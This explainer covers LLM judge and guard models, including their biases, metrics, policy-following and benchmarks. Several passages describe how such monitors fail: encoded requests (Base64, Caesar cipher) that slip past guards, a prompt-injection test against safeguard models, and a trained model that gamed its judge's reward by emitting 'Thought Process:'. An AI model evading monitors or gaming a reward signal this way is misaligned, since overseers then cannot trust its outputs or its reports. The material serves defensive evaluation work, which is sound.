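# Specialised LLM judge models for safety, bias, factuality and mathematical reasoning

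## What a judge model is and how it can be specialised

A judge model is a language model that scores, labels or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges to rank systems, filter training data, supply the reward signal when training a new model, and screen live conversations for harmful content. A general-purpose judge is an ordinary model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, given a prompt that says what to judge. A specialised judge is trained or equipped to judge one concern (safety, social bias, factual accuracy or mathematical reasoning) or to apply the standards of one profession. A guard model is a specialised judge that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

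Before language models could do this work, researchers either paid people to read and rate answers, which is slow and expensive, or used formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text. Word counts are of little use when a question has many good answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested strong language models as raters in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes this as the first systematic exploration of the approach. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 multi-turn questions, collected about 3,000 expert votes on the answers, and added 30,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models. GPT-4 agreed with the human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

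A judge that picks the answer people prefer may not pick the correct one. For example, in the 2023 study, GPT-4 judged answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In one case, it could solve the elementary problem when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was shown misled it.

### What goes in and what comes out

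Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the item being evaluated, C is the context joined to it, P is the language model and E is the evaluation the model generates. For a chatbot's reply, the context usually includes the user's request and the criteria for a good answer, and it may include a reference, which is a correct answer or trusted text for comparison. One of the simplest prompts in their survey requires the judge to answer yes or no to whether a given article supports a given sentence.

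A judge can evaluate one item at a time, a pair, or a longer list. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the results into scores, rankings and selections of the best candidates. Many judges also write a critique that explains the verdict. Comparing every pair among 20 models takes 190 judgments for each question, while scoring each answer alone takes 20. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences between answers, and that they shift when the judge model changes.

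### One score or a reasoned verdict

Some judges produce no text. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call these classifiers discriminative judges because they map a request and a response directly to a number. The guard model in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) is one, and scores each item on 14 categories of harm. An operator then chooses a threshold score above which an item counts as a violation. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items, the guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. An operator who can tolerate more false alarms can lower the threshold to catch more harmful items.

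A generative judge produces text, and current ones often reason at length before giving a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models with and without this reasoning on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. For the model with 4 billion parameters, reasoning added 10.5 percentage points of accuracy and used 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead added 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation. Because reasoning still takes more computation than giving only a score, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) proposes a single model that can switch between the two modes.

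Developers can train both kinds of judge further. In fine-tuning, they continue a model's training on items paired with the right verdict, supplied by human annotators or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own reasoning and verdicts, a program checks the verdicts and rewards correct ones, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a judge on 22,000 answer pairs, built so that they knew which answer was worse. For mathematics problems, the worse answer missed the known result; for chat requests, it was a reply to a deliberately garbled version of the request. The judge earned a reward of 1 for picking the better answer and 0 otherwise. This training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on RewardBench from 69.5% to 85.7%. On the harder JudgeBench, which counts a verdict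 only if it is right in both answer orders, the score rose from 32.3% to 42.0%, so the trained judge still failed on more than half of the pairs.

### How domain knowledge reaches a judge

Training stores knowledge in the model's parameters. A guard model trained on labelled examples of harmful requests needs no list of rules when it runs, so it is fast and uses little compute, but changing its categories requires retraining. A process reward model, which scores each step of a mathematical solution and not only the final answer, also learns its task through training.

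Developers can instead write the knowledge into the prompt. A policy is a written statement of what counts as a violation, and a rubric is a list of criteria, often with points attached. Jayarao and colleagues added a safety rubric that defined a proper refusal and also penalised refusing harmless requests. The rubric raised their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety comparisons from 84.2% to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% when the same model reasoned without the rubric. Accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.0% for their smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. This suggests that written criteria help only a model that can apply them. An operator can change written criteria overnight, but this is useful only if the judge is steerable, meaning that its verdicts change with the criteria.

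Another option is to give the judge the correct answer. In *ToolSmith* (2026), which evaluates AI research agents, GPT-4o receives a question, the correct answer and an agent's report, and decides whether the answer appears anywhere in the report. The judge needs little knowledge of the subject to do this, but a "yes" does not mean that the agent's reasoning was good. In the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, including a reference solution in the prompt cut GPT-4's failures from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without a reference solution cut them to 6 in 20. When the reference is a document instead of an answer key, the judge checks whether a claim is grounded, meaning that the document supports it, even if the document is wrong.

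Often nobody has the text needed to check a claim. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical report that states a dosage. If the current prescribing information is in neither the prompt nor the model's memory, the judge can rely only on its prior expectations, and careful reasoning won't recover the missing fact. Retrieval can fill the gap by finding passages in a document collection or on the web and passing them to the model. TALE, one of the systems surveyed, runs searches only when it doesn't yet have enough evidence for a verdict.

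A program can settle some questions by calculation or proof. It can run code against tests, compare two formulas symbolically, or pass a proof to a formal proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in its own formal language. These checks are more limited than they seem. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite an audit of answer-matching programs for mathematics in which four common configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently, such as "0.5" for "1/2". Lean does not make this kind of mistake, but it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person or another system still has to judge whether that statement captures the original problem.

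Developers combine these routes. In MATH-VF, another system that You and colleagues describe, a language model translates informal reasoning into formal statements, and other models and tools then verify them step by step.

### Measuring a judge

Suppose two judges each assess the same 100 answers, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. Judge A accepts everything. Judge B accepts 64 of the sound answers and rejects 16 of the flawed ones. Both are right 80 times out of 100, but Judge A is useless because it never rejects a flawed answer.

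| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Valid acceptance rate (share of sound items accepted) | 100% | 80% |
| Flaw detection rate (share of flawed items rejected) | 0% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two rates) | 50% | 80% |
| F1, counting flawed items as the target | 0 | 0.62 |
| F1, counting sound items as the target | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Judge A's balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. F1, the most common measure in papers on guard models, is less reliable. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that should have been flagged) and recall (the share of items that should have been flagged that the judge did flag), and it ignores items that the judge correctly left unflagged. Its value therefore depends on which class counts as the target. When sound answers are the target, Judge A comes out ahead on F1 despite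 doing no better than chance.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that the problem arises in practice. On 1,000 items of which 8.3% were violations, one judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the clean items, while a second caught 57% and passed 92%. Accuracy and F1 both favoured the second judge; balanced accuracy favoured the first, at 81% to 75%. (A judge that accepted everything would have had an accuracy of 91.7%, better than either.)

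Their argument for balanced accuracy starts from what evaluators usually want, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. If a share x of a model's answers is flawed, a judge will report a share of

y = d·x + r·(1 − x),

where d is the flaw detection rate and r is the rate at which the judge rejects sound items. When two models truly differ by Δx, the judge reports a difference of (d − r)·Δx. The factor d − r, known as Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For Judge B it is 0.6, so a model with 20% flawed answers appears to have 32%, a model with 30% appears to have 38%, and a true gap of ten points shrinks to six. Judge A reports no flaws in either model. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing among three judges by balanced accuracy found the one that best ranked the models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

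Balanced accuracy is good for comparing models but weaker for other uses. A judge that accepts every sound item and catches 60% of flaws has the same balanced accuracy as one that catches every flaw and accepts 60% of sound items. A hospital or a chat service would care which of the two it used, so the two separate rates are also useful. Plain accuracy is usually enough for pairwise comparisons, because the better answer can be placed first and second equally often.

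The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in different papers. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, it means blocking safe content, whereas Gupta and Joshi use it for rewarding an incorrect response. The meaning also varies within work on proof grading. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026), it means rejecting a valid proof, but in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), it means missing an error. It is clearer to say that a judge accepts a flawed item or rejects a sound one.

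### A judge's own biases

"Bias" also has two senses in this field. A judge may be used to detect social or political bias in a text. Any judge may also be biased itself, meaning that irrelevant features of the material sway its verdicts.

The order of the answers is the best-known such feature. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. Newer models still have this problem. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the order changed between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of verdicts, depending on the judge. Some of these changes probably occurred because the judges could not call close pairs a tie. Judges usually favour the first answer. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found this bias on all five criteria, including safety and truthfulness,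 and in all five languages. Evaluators can run each comparison in both orders and count a split verdict as a tie, but this doubles the number of judgements. Whitehouse and colleagues addressed the problem in training, with a version of their reward given only when the judge was right in both orders. A judge that scores one answer at a time avoids the problem.

Length is harder to deal with because people also like long answers, and a longer answer may well be better. *PRIMEAPE* therefore compares judges with human raters. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less.

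A judge's preference for its own output is similarly hard to interpret. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher, but Zheng and colleagues did not think their data could establish a bias. A model that ranks its own answers first may simply write good answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), on medical evaluation, avoids this problem by comparing the rank an answer receives from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer receives from other judges.

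Researchers disagree about what counts as a bias in a judge model. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve biases, including susceptibility to fake citations and a tendency to overlook faulty logic when the final result looks right. Zhou and colleagues would class the second as a judgment error, a failure of knowledge or reasoning, because they define a bias as a systematic response to something irrelevant. The distinction matters in practice because a reference or a search may correct an error without reducing a bias. To isolate bias, Zhou and colleagues took only comparisons that a judge had got right, added an irrelevant feature, and measured the share of verdicts that became wrong. Across twelve features, that share was 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

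These weaknesses do more damage when a judge supplies the reward in training, because the model being trained can learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the judge readily rewarded phrases that sound like the start of an argument. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

The two senses of bias can also overlap in one judge. Zhou and colleagues put a statement of the writer's race, such as "I am black", in front of the better of two answers. One reward model built on Llama 3.1 then changed 55.0% of its correct verdicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 12.7%. Some of these changes may be a reaction to an irrelevant opening sentence rather than to race. Even so, developers have reason to run this test on a judge before using it to assess social bias.

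## Safety judges: fixed harm categories and written policies

Whether a request or a response counts as harmful depends partly on where a service runs and what it is for. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request about alcohol, which is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and fine elsewhere. Journalists need accurate descriptions of violence or drug use that general-purpose chatbots often restrict. Some developers train a guard model on one fixed list of harms, which suits some services better than others. Others train a judge to read a policy that each operator writes.

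### How a fixed-category guard works

Inan and colleagues at Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and it set the pattern for guards with fixed categories. It is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to label conversations. Its six harm categories are violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

For each item, a program fills in a prompt template. The template opens with an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, followed by the harm categories with a description of each, and then the conversation. It ends with an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the answer is "unsafe", to list the violated categories on a second line. For example, if a user asks how to buy a handgun without a background check, the guard should write "unsafe"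 and then the code for the weapons category.

The first word also supplies a score. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a number, called a logit, for every word it could write next, and turns these numbers into probabilities. Counting only the two permitted words, the probability of "unsafe" is

p = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᵘ⁻ˢ⁾),

where u is the logit for "unsafe" and s is the logit for "safe". If u is larger than s by 1, p is 0.73; if it is smaller by 1, p is 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags only the first of these items, and with a threshold of 0.25 it flags both. A score of 0.73 does not mean a 73% chance that the item is harmful, however, unless someone has checked the scores against labelled cases.

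The method is fast because the guard generates only a few tokens (words or pieces of words). *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.83 seconds and 3.4 tokens per item for Llama Guard 3, a later version with 8 billion parameters.

An operator could in principle replace the harm list, since it is part of the prompt, but the model's training still strongly influences its verdicts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave a Llama Guard model the full moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, and it still did worse than the general-purpose model Meta had built it from.

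### Newer guards and their errors

Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, adds a "controversial" level between safe and unsafe. Controversial items count as unsafe in the strict setting and as safe in the loose one. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both settings on a range of text benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter version did better with the loose setting on users' prompts (an average F1 of 84.2% against 76.8%) and with the strict setting on chatbots' responses (78.8% against 76.3%). An operator who screens both may want a different setting for each.

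Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and also accepts images, did worse on text than its smaller predecessor. Zhu and colleagues measured an average F1 of 62.8% on prompts, against 67.7% for Llama Guard 3.

*TRACE*, published in August 2026, compares 18 guard models on harder material. Four reasoning models responded to 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, covering nine kinds of risk and ten ways of disguising a harmful request. Other developers had altered two of these models so that they rarely refuse. This produced 5,000 usable examples, each with a prompt, the reasoning the model wrote before answering, and its final response. The guards then labelled each part. The table shows some of the guards' F1 scores for detecting unsafe items.

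| Guard model | Parameters | Prompts | Reasoning | Final responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 7 billion | 39.9% | 24.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 73.1% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 85.5% | 71.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 billion | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
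| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |

On all three parts, the smallest Qwen3Guard beats every Llama Guard, including one with 20 times as many parameters.

Most guards scored lowest on reasoning. Averaged over all 18, F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final responses and 66.3% on reasoning. Developers train most guards on prompts and final responses, and reasoning can be harmful even when the final response is not. In one example, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security, and the model works through ways of concealing it before refusing. A guard that checks only the refusal will pass the response, which is a problem if the service shows the reasoning to users.

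Models with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of errors. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 flagged safe items at a much higher rate than they missed harmful ones, so they would block a lot of ordinary conversation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed harmful items at a higher rate than they flagged safe ones. PolyGuard was the most balanced on prompts, missing 9.6% of the harmful ones and flagging 9.1% of the safe ones.

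Even the best guards did poorly when the attacker had encoded the request with a simple method such as Base64 or a Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter along the alphabet). YuFeng-XGuard's F1 on final responses fell to 35.2% and PolyGuard's to 29.9%.

*TRACE* took its reference labels from a vote among three general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5. People relabelled an item only when no model in the majority had supported its label with a genuine quotation from the text. The scores therefore measure agreement with general-purpose judges, and a guard loses points whenever its definition of harm differs from theirs. This may help explain why naming the type of harm was much harder than detecting it. PolyGuard had the highest F1 for detecting harmful prompts but only 16.6% for assigning them to the correct one of nine categories. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which OpenAI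 trained to work from a policy in its prompt, categorised them best, at 62.3%.

### Judges that read a policy at run time

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled using a policy. The classifier is not given the policy itself, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common.

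OpenAI released the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in October 2025. They take the policy as an input alongside the content, then write out their reasoning and a conclusion. The policy can cover more than safety in the usual sense. For example, a gaming forum could use one of the models to find posts about cheating, and a review site could look for reviews that seem fake. The models follow the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool that the company trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the judgements of human experts.

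OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the judge received several policies at once and scored a point only if its verdict was correct under all of them.

| Model | Items correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (no safeguard training) | 32.5% |
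| gpt-oss-20b (no safeguard training) | 32.1% |

Training to apply policies raised the 120-billion-parameter model's score by almost 14 points, above that of gpt-5-thinking, then a leading general-purpose model. The scores look low partly because errors accumulate across policies. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right 86% of the time on each policy would be right on five policies at once only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

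The 120-billion-parameter safeguard model did not outperform gpt-5-thinking on every test. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages that users sent to a chatbot, its F1 was 79.3%, compared with 81.0% for gpt-5-thinking.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. A written policy is therefore most useful when a risk is new or changing, or when an operator has too few examples to train on.

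The written reasoning helps an operator find out why a verdict went wrong, but OpenAI warns that it can include rules that are not in the supplied policy. Another weakness is that the content being judged may contain instructions aimed at the judge. In a test where a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against the operator's instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b, which lacks the safeguard training, resisted 64% of the time. This tested the models as chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence of how they behave as judges.

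Majumdar and colleagues tested how much detail a policy needs. They split Bluesky's policy into short definitions of each label (242 words), the principles behind the rules (1,574 words) and detailed rules on each label's scope and exceptions (1,198 words). They then tested general-purpose models on 1,000 random posts, giving them different combinations of these parts. With only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts (2.7%) were harmful, so small differences between models mean little.

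Gemini 3.5 performed about as well with earlier moderation decisions (an F1 of 0.59) as with written rules. But using the decisions cost about three times as much, and open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) took more than six times as long with them. Written rules are therefore cheaper for an operator who already has them.

### Screening with small classifiers first

A judge that reasons about every message is too slow and expensive for a large service. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. To limit the cost in areas such as biology and self-harm, the company first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might belong to the area, and Safety Reasoner then examines only that content.

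Suppose a service handles a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. A small classifier catches 95% of the harmful messages and also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It passes on 950 harmful and 19,980 harmless messages, so the large judge processes about 2% of the traffic. If the large judge catches 90% of the harmful messages it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the service blocks 855 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones. The cascade removes most of the small classifier's false alarms with a small fraction of the compute needed to run the large judge on every message.

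However, the large judge cannot catch a harmful message that the small classifier misses. In the example, the cascade catches 85.5% of the harm, less than either stage catches alone. OpenAI therefore sets its first classifiers for high recall, accepting many false alarms to miss little harm. The encrypted requests in *TRACE* would be a problem for such a system, because a small classifier that cannot decode them will not pass them on.

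OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background. The user sees the reply without delay, and the system intervenes afterwards if the verdict is "unsafe". This suits content that does little harm in a few seconds, but a user may copy dangerous instructions before the system intervenes.

### Learning when to reason

A single model can also save computation by reasoning only about difficult cases. Kazemi Rad and colleagues at the bank Capital One trained AdaGuard, which receives a user's message and a list of policies and returns a verdict of "compliance" or "violation" for each policy. It first predicts whether each policy will be easy or hard to judge, then gives an immediate verdict on the easy ones and writes out its reasoning on the hard ones. An operator can also switch reasoning off or require it for every policy.

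Kazemi Rad and colleagues built the training data by turning the categories in public safety datasets into many differently worded policies. Three models judged each message-policy pair, and their level of agreement determined whether the pair counted as easy or hard. AdaGuard first learned from worked examples, which made it more accurate, but it also almost stopped reasoning. It reasoned for only 0.4% of policies when it could choose whether to reason.

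Reinforcement learning restored the reasoning where it was useful. Whenever the model chose to reason, the training program also had it judge the same policy without reasoning, and compared the two verdicts to measure what the reasoning had changed.

| Verdict without reasoning | Verdict with reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.5 |
| Right | Right, on a hard case | +1.0 |
| Right | Right, on an easy case | +0.8 |
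| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

The largest reward goes to reasoning that corrects a mistake, and the largest penalty to reasoning that causes one. Unnecessary reasoning on an easy case earns 0.8, slightly less than the 1.0 for a correct immediate verdict. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, rates the quality of the reasoning, and a good rating can raise the reward by up to half. If this bonus applied to easy cases, well-written reasoning could earn 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the model would learn to write elegant reasoning for every case. Kazemi Rad and colleagues therefore give no bonus when the immediate verdict and the verdict after reasoning are both right.

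Without the comparison with the unreasoned verdict, the model was reasoning about nearly every policy within 60 training steps. With both the comparison and the quality rating, it reasoned about only 37% of policies and was as accurate as versions that always reasoned.

Reasoning improved accuracy modestly. Towards the end of training, when AdaGuard reasoned about a policy, it corrected a wrong verdict about 23% of the time and changed a right one to wrong about 17% of the time. It still performed much worse on hard cases than on easy ones, with F1 scores of 63.5% and 90.0% respectively on the test policies.

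Kazemi Rad and colleagues then compared AdaGuard with other judges on a set of public safety benchmarks and their own policy test.

| Judge | Average F1 | Seconds per item | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 74.6% | 0.8 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 90.5% | 8.1 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 90.0% | 22.1 | 570 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 82.0% | 63.0 | 1,600 |
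| Gemma-4-26b, no guard training | 90.3% | 3.9 | 121 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 89.3% | 2.6 | 116 |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 89.7% | 11.6 | 1,069 |
| AdaGuard, choosing when to reason | 90.3% | 7.5 | 669 |

More reasoning did not reliably give better verdicts. At high effort, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took almost eight times as long as at low effort, and its F1 score was 8.5 points lower. An operator should therefore test each effort setting before choosing the highest.

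Gemma-4-26b, a general-purpose model with no guard training, tied with AdaGuard and was faster than AdaGuard's mode that chooses when to reason. AdaGuard has about 4 billion parameters, so it needs much less memory than Gemma. With reasoning switched off, AdaGuard was also faster than Gemma and scored one point lower. The policy test used 20 categories kept out of training, but it is not fully independent evidence because it came from the same synthetic process as the training data.

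### Whether judges follow the policy

A judge could score well on new policies without following them. Most safety policies are similar, so the idea of harm it learned in training would usually lead it to the right answer. To check whether judges do this, Alloula and colleagues tested them on policies that contradict their training.

They think of a verdict as having two steps. The judge first works out what the content is about and how severe it is, and then applies the policy to that description. Steerability concerns the second step. For N items, they measure it as

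Steer = (1/N) × (number of items whose verdict changes when policy s′ replaces policy s).

A judge that changed the wrong verdicts would also score well on this measure, so they report accuracy under the new policy too. They could work out the correct verdicts because professional annotators had already labelled each item's category and severity.

The study covered 13 judges, ten general-purpose models and three with safety training. Surprisingly, removing the policy altogether changed accuracy by only about 0.02, so the judges had evidently already learned a similar policy in training.

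Alloula and colleagues then tested the judges with two new policies. One classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classed every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a neutral request such as where to find resources on self-harm. On a set of prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts but changed about 5% on average. Their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

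Alloula and colleagues tested whether judges fail in this way because they cannot follow complicated instructions. They kept the same rules but removed the word "safety", and had the judges sort the prompts into class 1 and class 2, defined exactly as safe and unsafe had been. Steerability more than doubled, though it still fell short of what the new policies required. The judges could therefore follow much more of the policy than their safety verdicts showed, but the association with safety kept them from doing so.

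Another test used a policy under which only ball sports are unsafe. Most judges applied it correctly to every item in a set about sport, so they could follow an odd rule when it didn't conflict with their training. But several judges made mistakes on harmful content unrelated to ball sports, which this policy allowed. The Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, got between 15% and 45% of these items wrong. Llama Guard and Nvidia's Nemotron guard also did poorly.

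Safety judges may resist changes to their instructions partly because developers trained them to, as Alloula and colleagues note. This makes them harder to misuse than a guard that accepts any redefinition of "unsafe", but a service whose operator has an unusual policy ends up enforcing the policy of whichever laboratory trained the judge. Neutral class names are an easy remedy to try. Agreement with human labels is a poor guide to whether the remedy has worked, because the study found no consistent relation between a judge's steerability and its accuracy. A better check is to change one rule, relabel a sample by hand, and count how many of the verdicts that should change actually do.

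These findings also affect how to read AdaGuard's results. Its test policies were newly worded but came from ordinary safety categories, so they seldom required the judge to approve something it had learned to reject. In the Bluesky experiment, however, detailed rules did change many verdicts, probably because they mostly narrowed broad labels and added exceptions, which a judge can follow more easily than a reversal of what it learned about self-harm.

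### Explaining new words

Judges also become outdated as language changes. People invent slang, sometimes to get past moderation, and a judge trained earlier may not recognise it. Alloula and colleagues call a judge context-sensitive if its verdicts change when it is given an explanation of the content. In terms of their two steps, the explanation affects how the judge understands the item but does not change the policy.

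For this test they wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or references to events after July 2024, near the judges' training cutoff. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. With explanations, Command A and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model came close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Explanations attached to the wrong prompts did little harm, so the improvement came from their content.

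Explanations did not consistently help on the prompts in other languages, about half of which relied on local knowledge. Most of the judges could probably already interpret the local terms. Across both sets, the judges changed their verdicts more often when a prompt contained words that are rare on the web. A glossary of recent slang is therefore useful to add to a prompt, and it is far quicker to update than a model. It will help little with terms that the judge already interprets confidently, even if wrongly.

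### Disagreement between judges

An operator without a reference answer might ask several judges and trust them when they agree. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, examined when this works. Six general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered yes-or-no questions about responses written by GPT-4o-mini. The questions covered whether each response was safe, helpful and culturally sensitive, and whether it refused, explained itself or gave warnings. One group of 300 requests asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Another 56 requests concerned overt harms such as violence and crime.

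On the advice requests, the judges agreed about safety 73.8% of the time in English. This sounds respectable, but it is misleading when most verdicts are the same. Two judges that each called 90% of responses safe, choosing them at random, would agree 82% of the time. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore also used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

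An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

| Question about the response (English) | Alpha, advice and decisions | Alpha, violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

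The judges agreed well on whether a response to a violent or criminal request was a refusal, which is visible in the text. Their agreement on whether financial advice was safe was no better than chance. Much of the difference came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. Both that policy and its opposite are defensible, and without human labels, the study cannot show which judges were right.

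A written rule about financial advice would probably make the judges agree more often, though the steerability experiments suggest that some disagreements would remain. A majority vote is no substitute for such a rule, because its result would reflect whichever unwritten policy was most common among the chosen models.

Individual judges were not always self-consistent either. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a response safe in English but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, although the English version lacked them too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that this judge was generally better at recognising what a response contained than what it left out. If a policy requires a disclaimer, the judge may therefore need a separate question about whether the disclaimer is there.

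### Finding the relevant policy

An organisation may have dozens of policies, and a judge needs to apply the right one. This is especially difficult when judging AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and file systems. For example, deleting a file may be harmless in a personal folder but require approval on a shared system.

In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with 4 billion parameters to choose which policies to apply. The judge reads the full record of what an agent did and a short description of the scope of each policy in a library. It then requests the full text of the policies that seem to apply, and uses them to decide whether the agent's behaviour was safe and explain why. The standard library has 30 policies with 358 clauses.

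Jiang and colleagues generated more than 20,000 agent records and matched each to a policy. During training they shuffled the order of the policies, changed their identifiers and added decoys, so that the judge had to rely on the content of each description. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the judge for a correctly formed answer, for requesting the right policy and for the right verdict.

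The share of records for which the judge requested the right policy rose from 94.4% to 98.5% during this stage, but the average number of policies it requested also rose, from 1.9 to 3.2. The reward counted a selection as correct if it included the right policy, with no penalty for extra ones, so part of the gain may come from requesting more policies. The judge still chose decoys less than 1% of the time.

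RePolicy reached an average F1 of 88.2% across six benchmarks of agent behaviour, compared with 84.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the improvement came from training on agent records, which raised the original model's score from 58.5% to 85.8% without the policy selection step. Adding that step contributed another 2.4 points. Llama Guard 4 and the largest Qwen3Guard scored just over 40% on these records, which are unlike the conversations they were trained on. RePolicy's second-highest score was on a benchmark that contains only harmful behaviour and so cannot measure false alarms.

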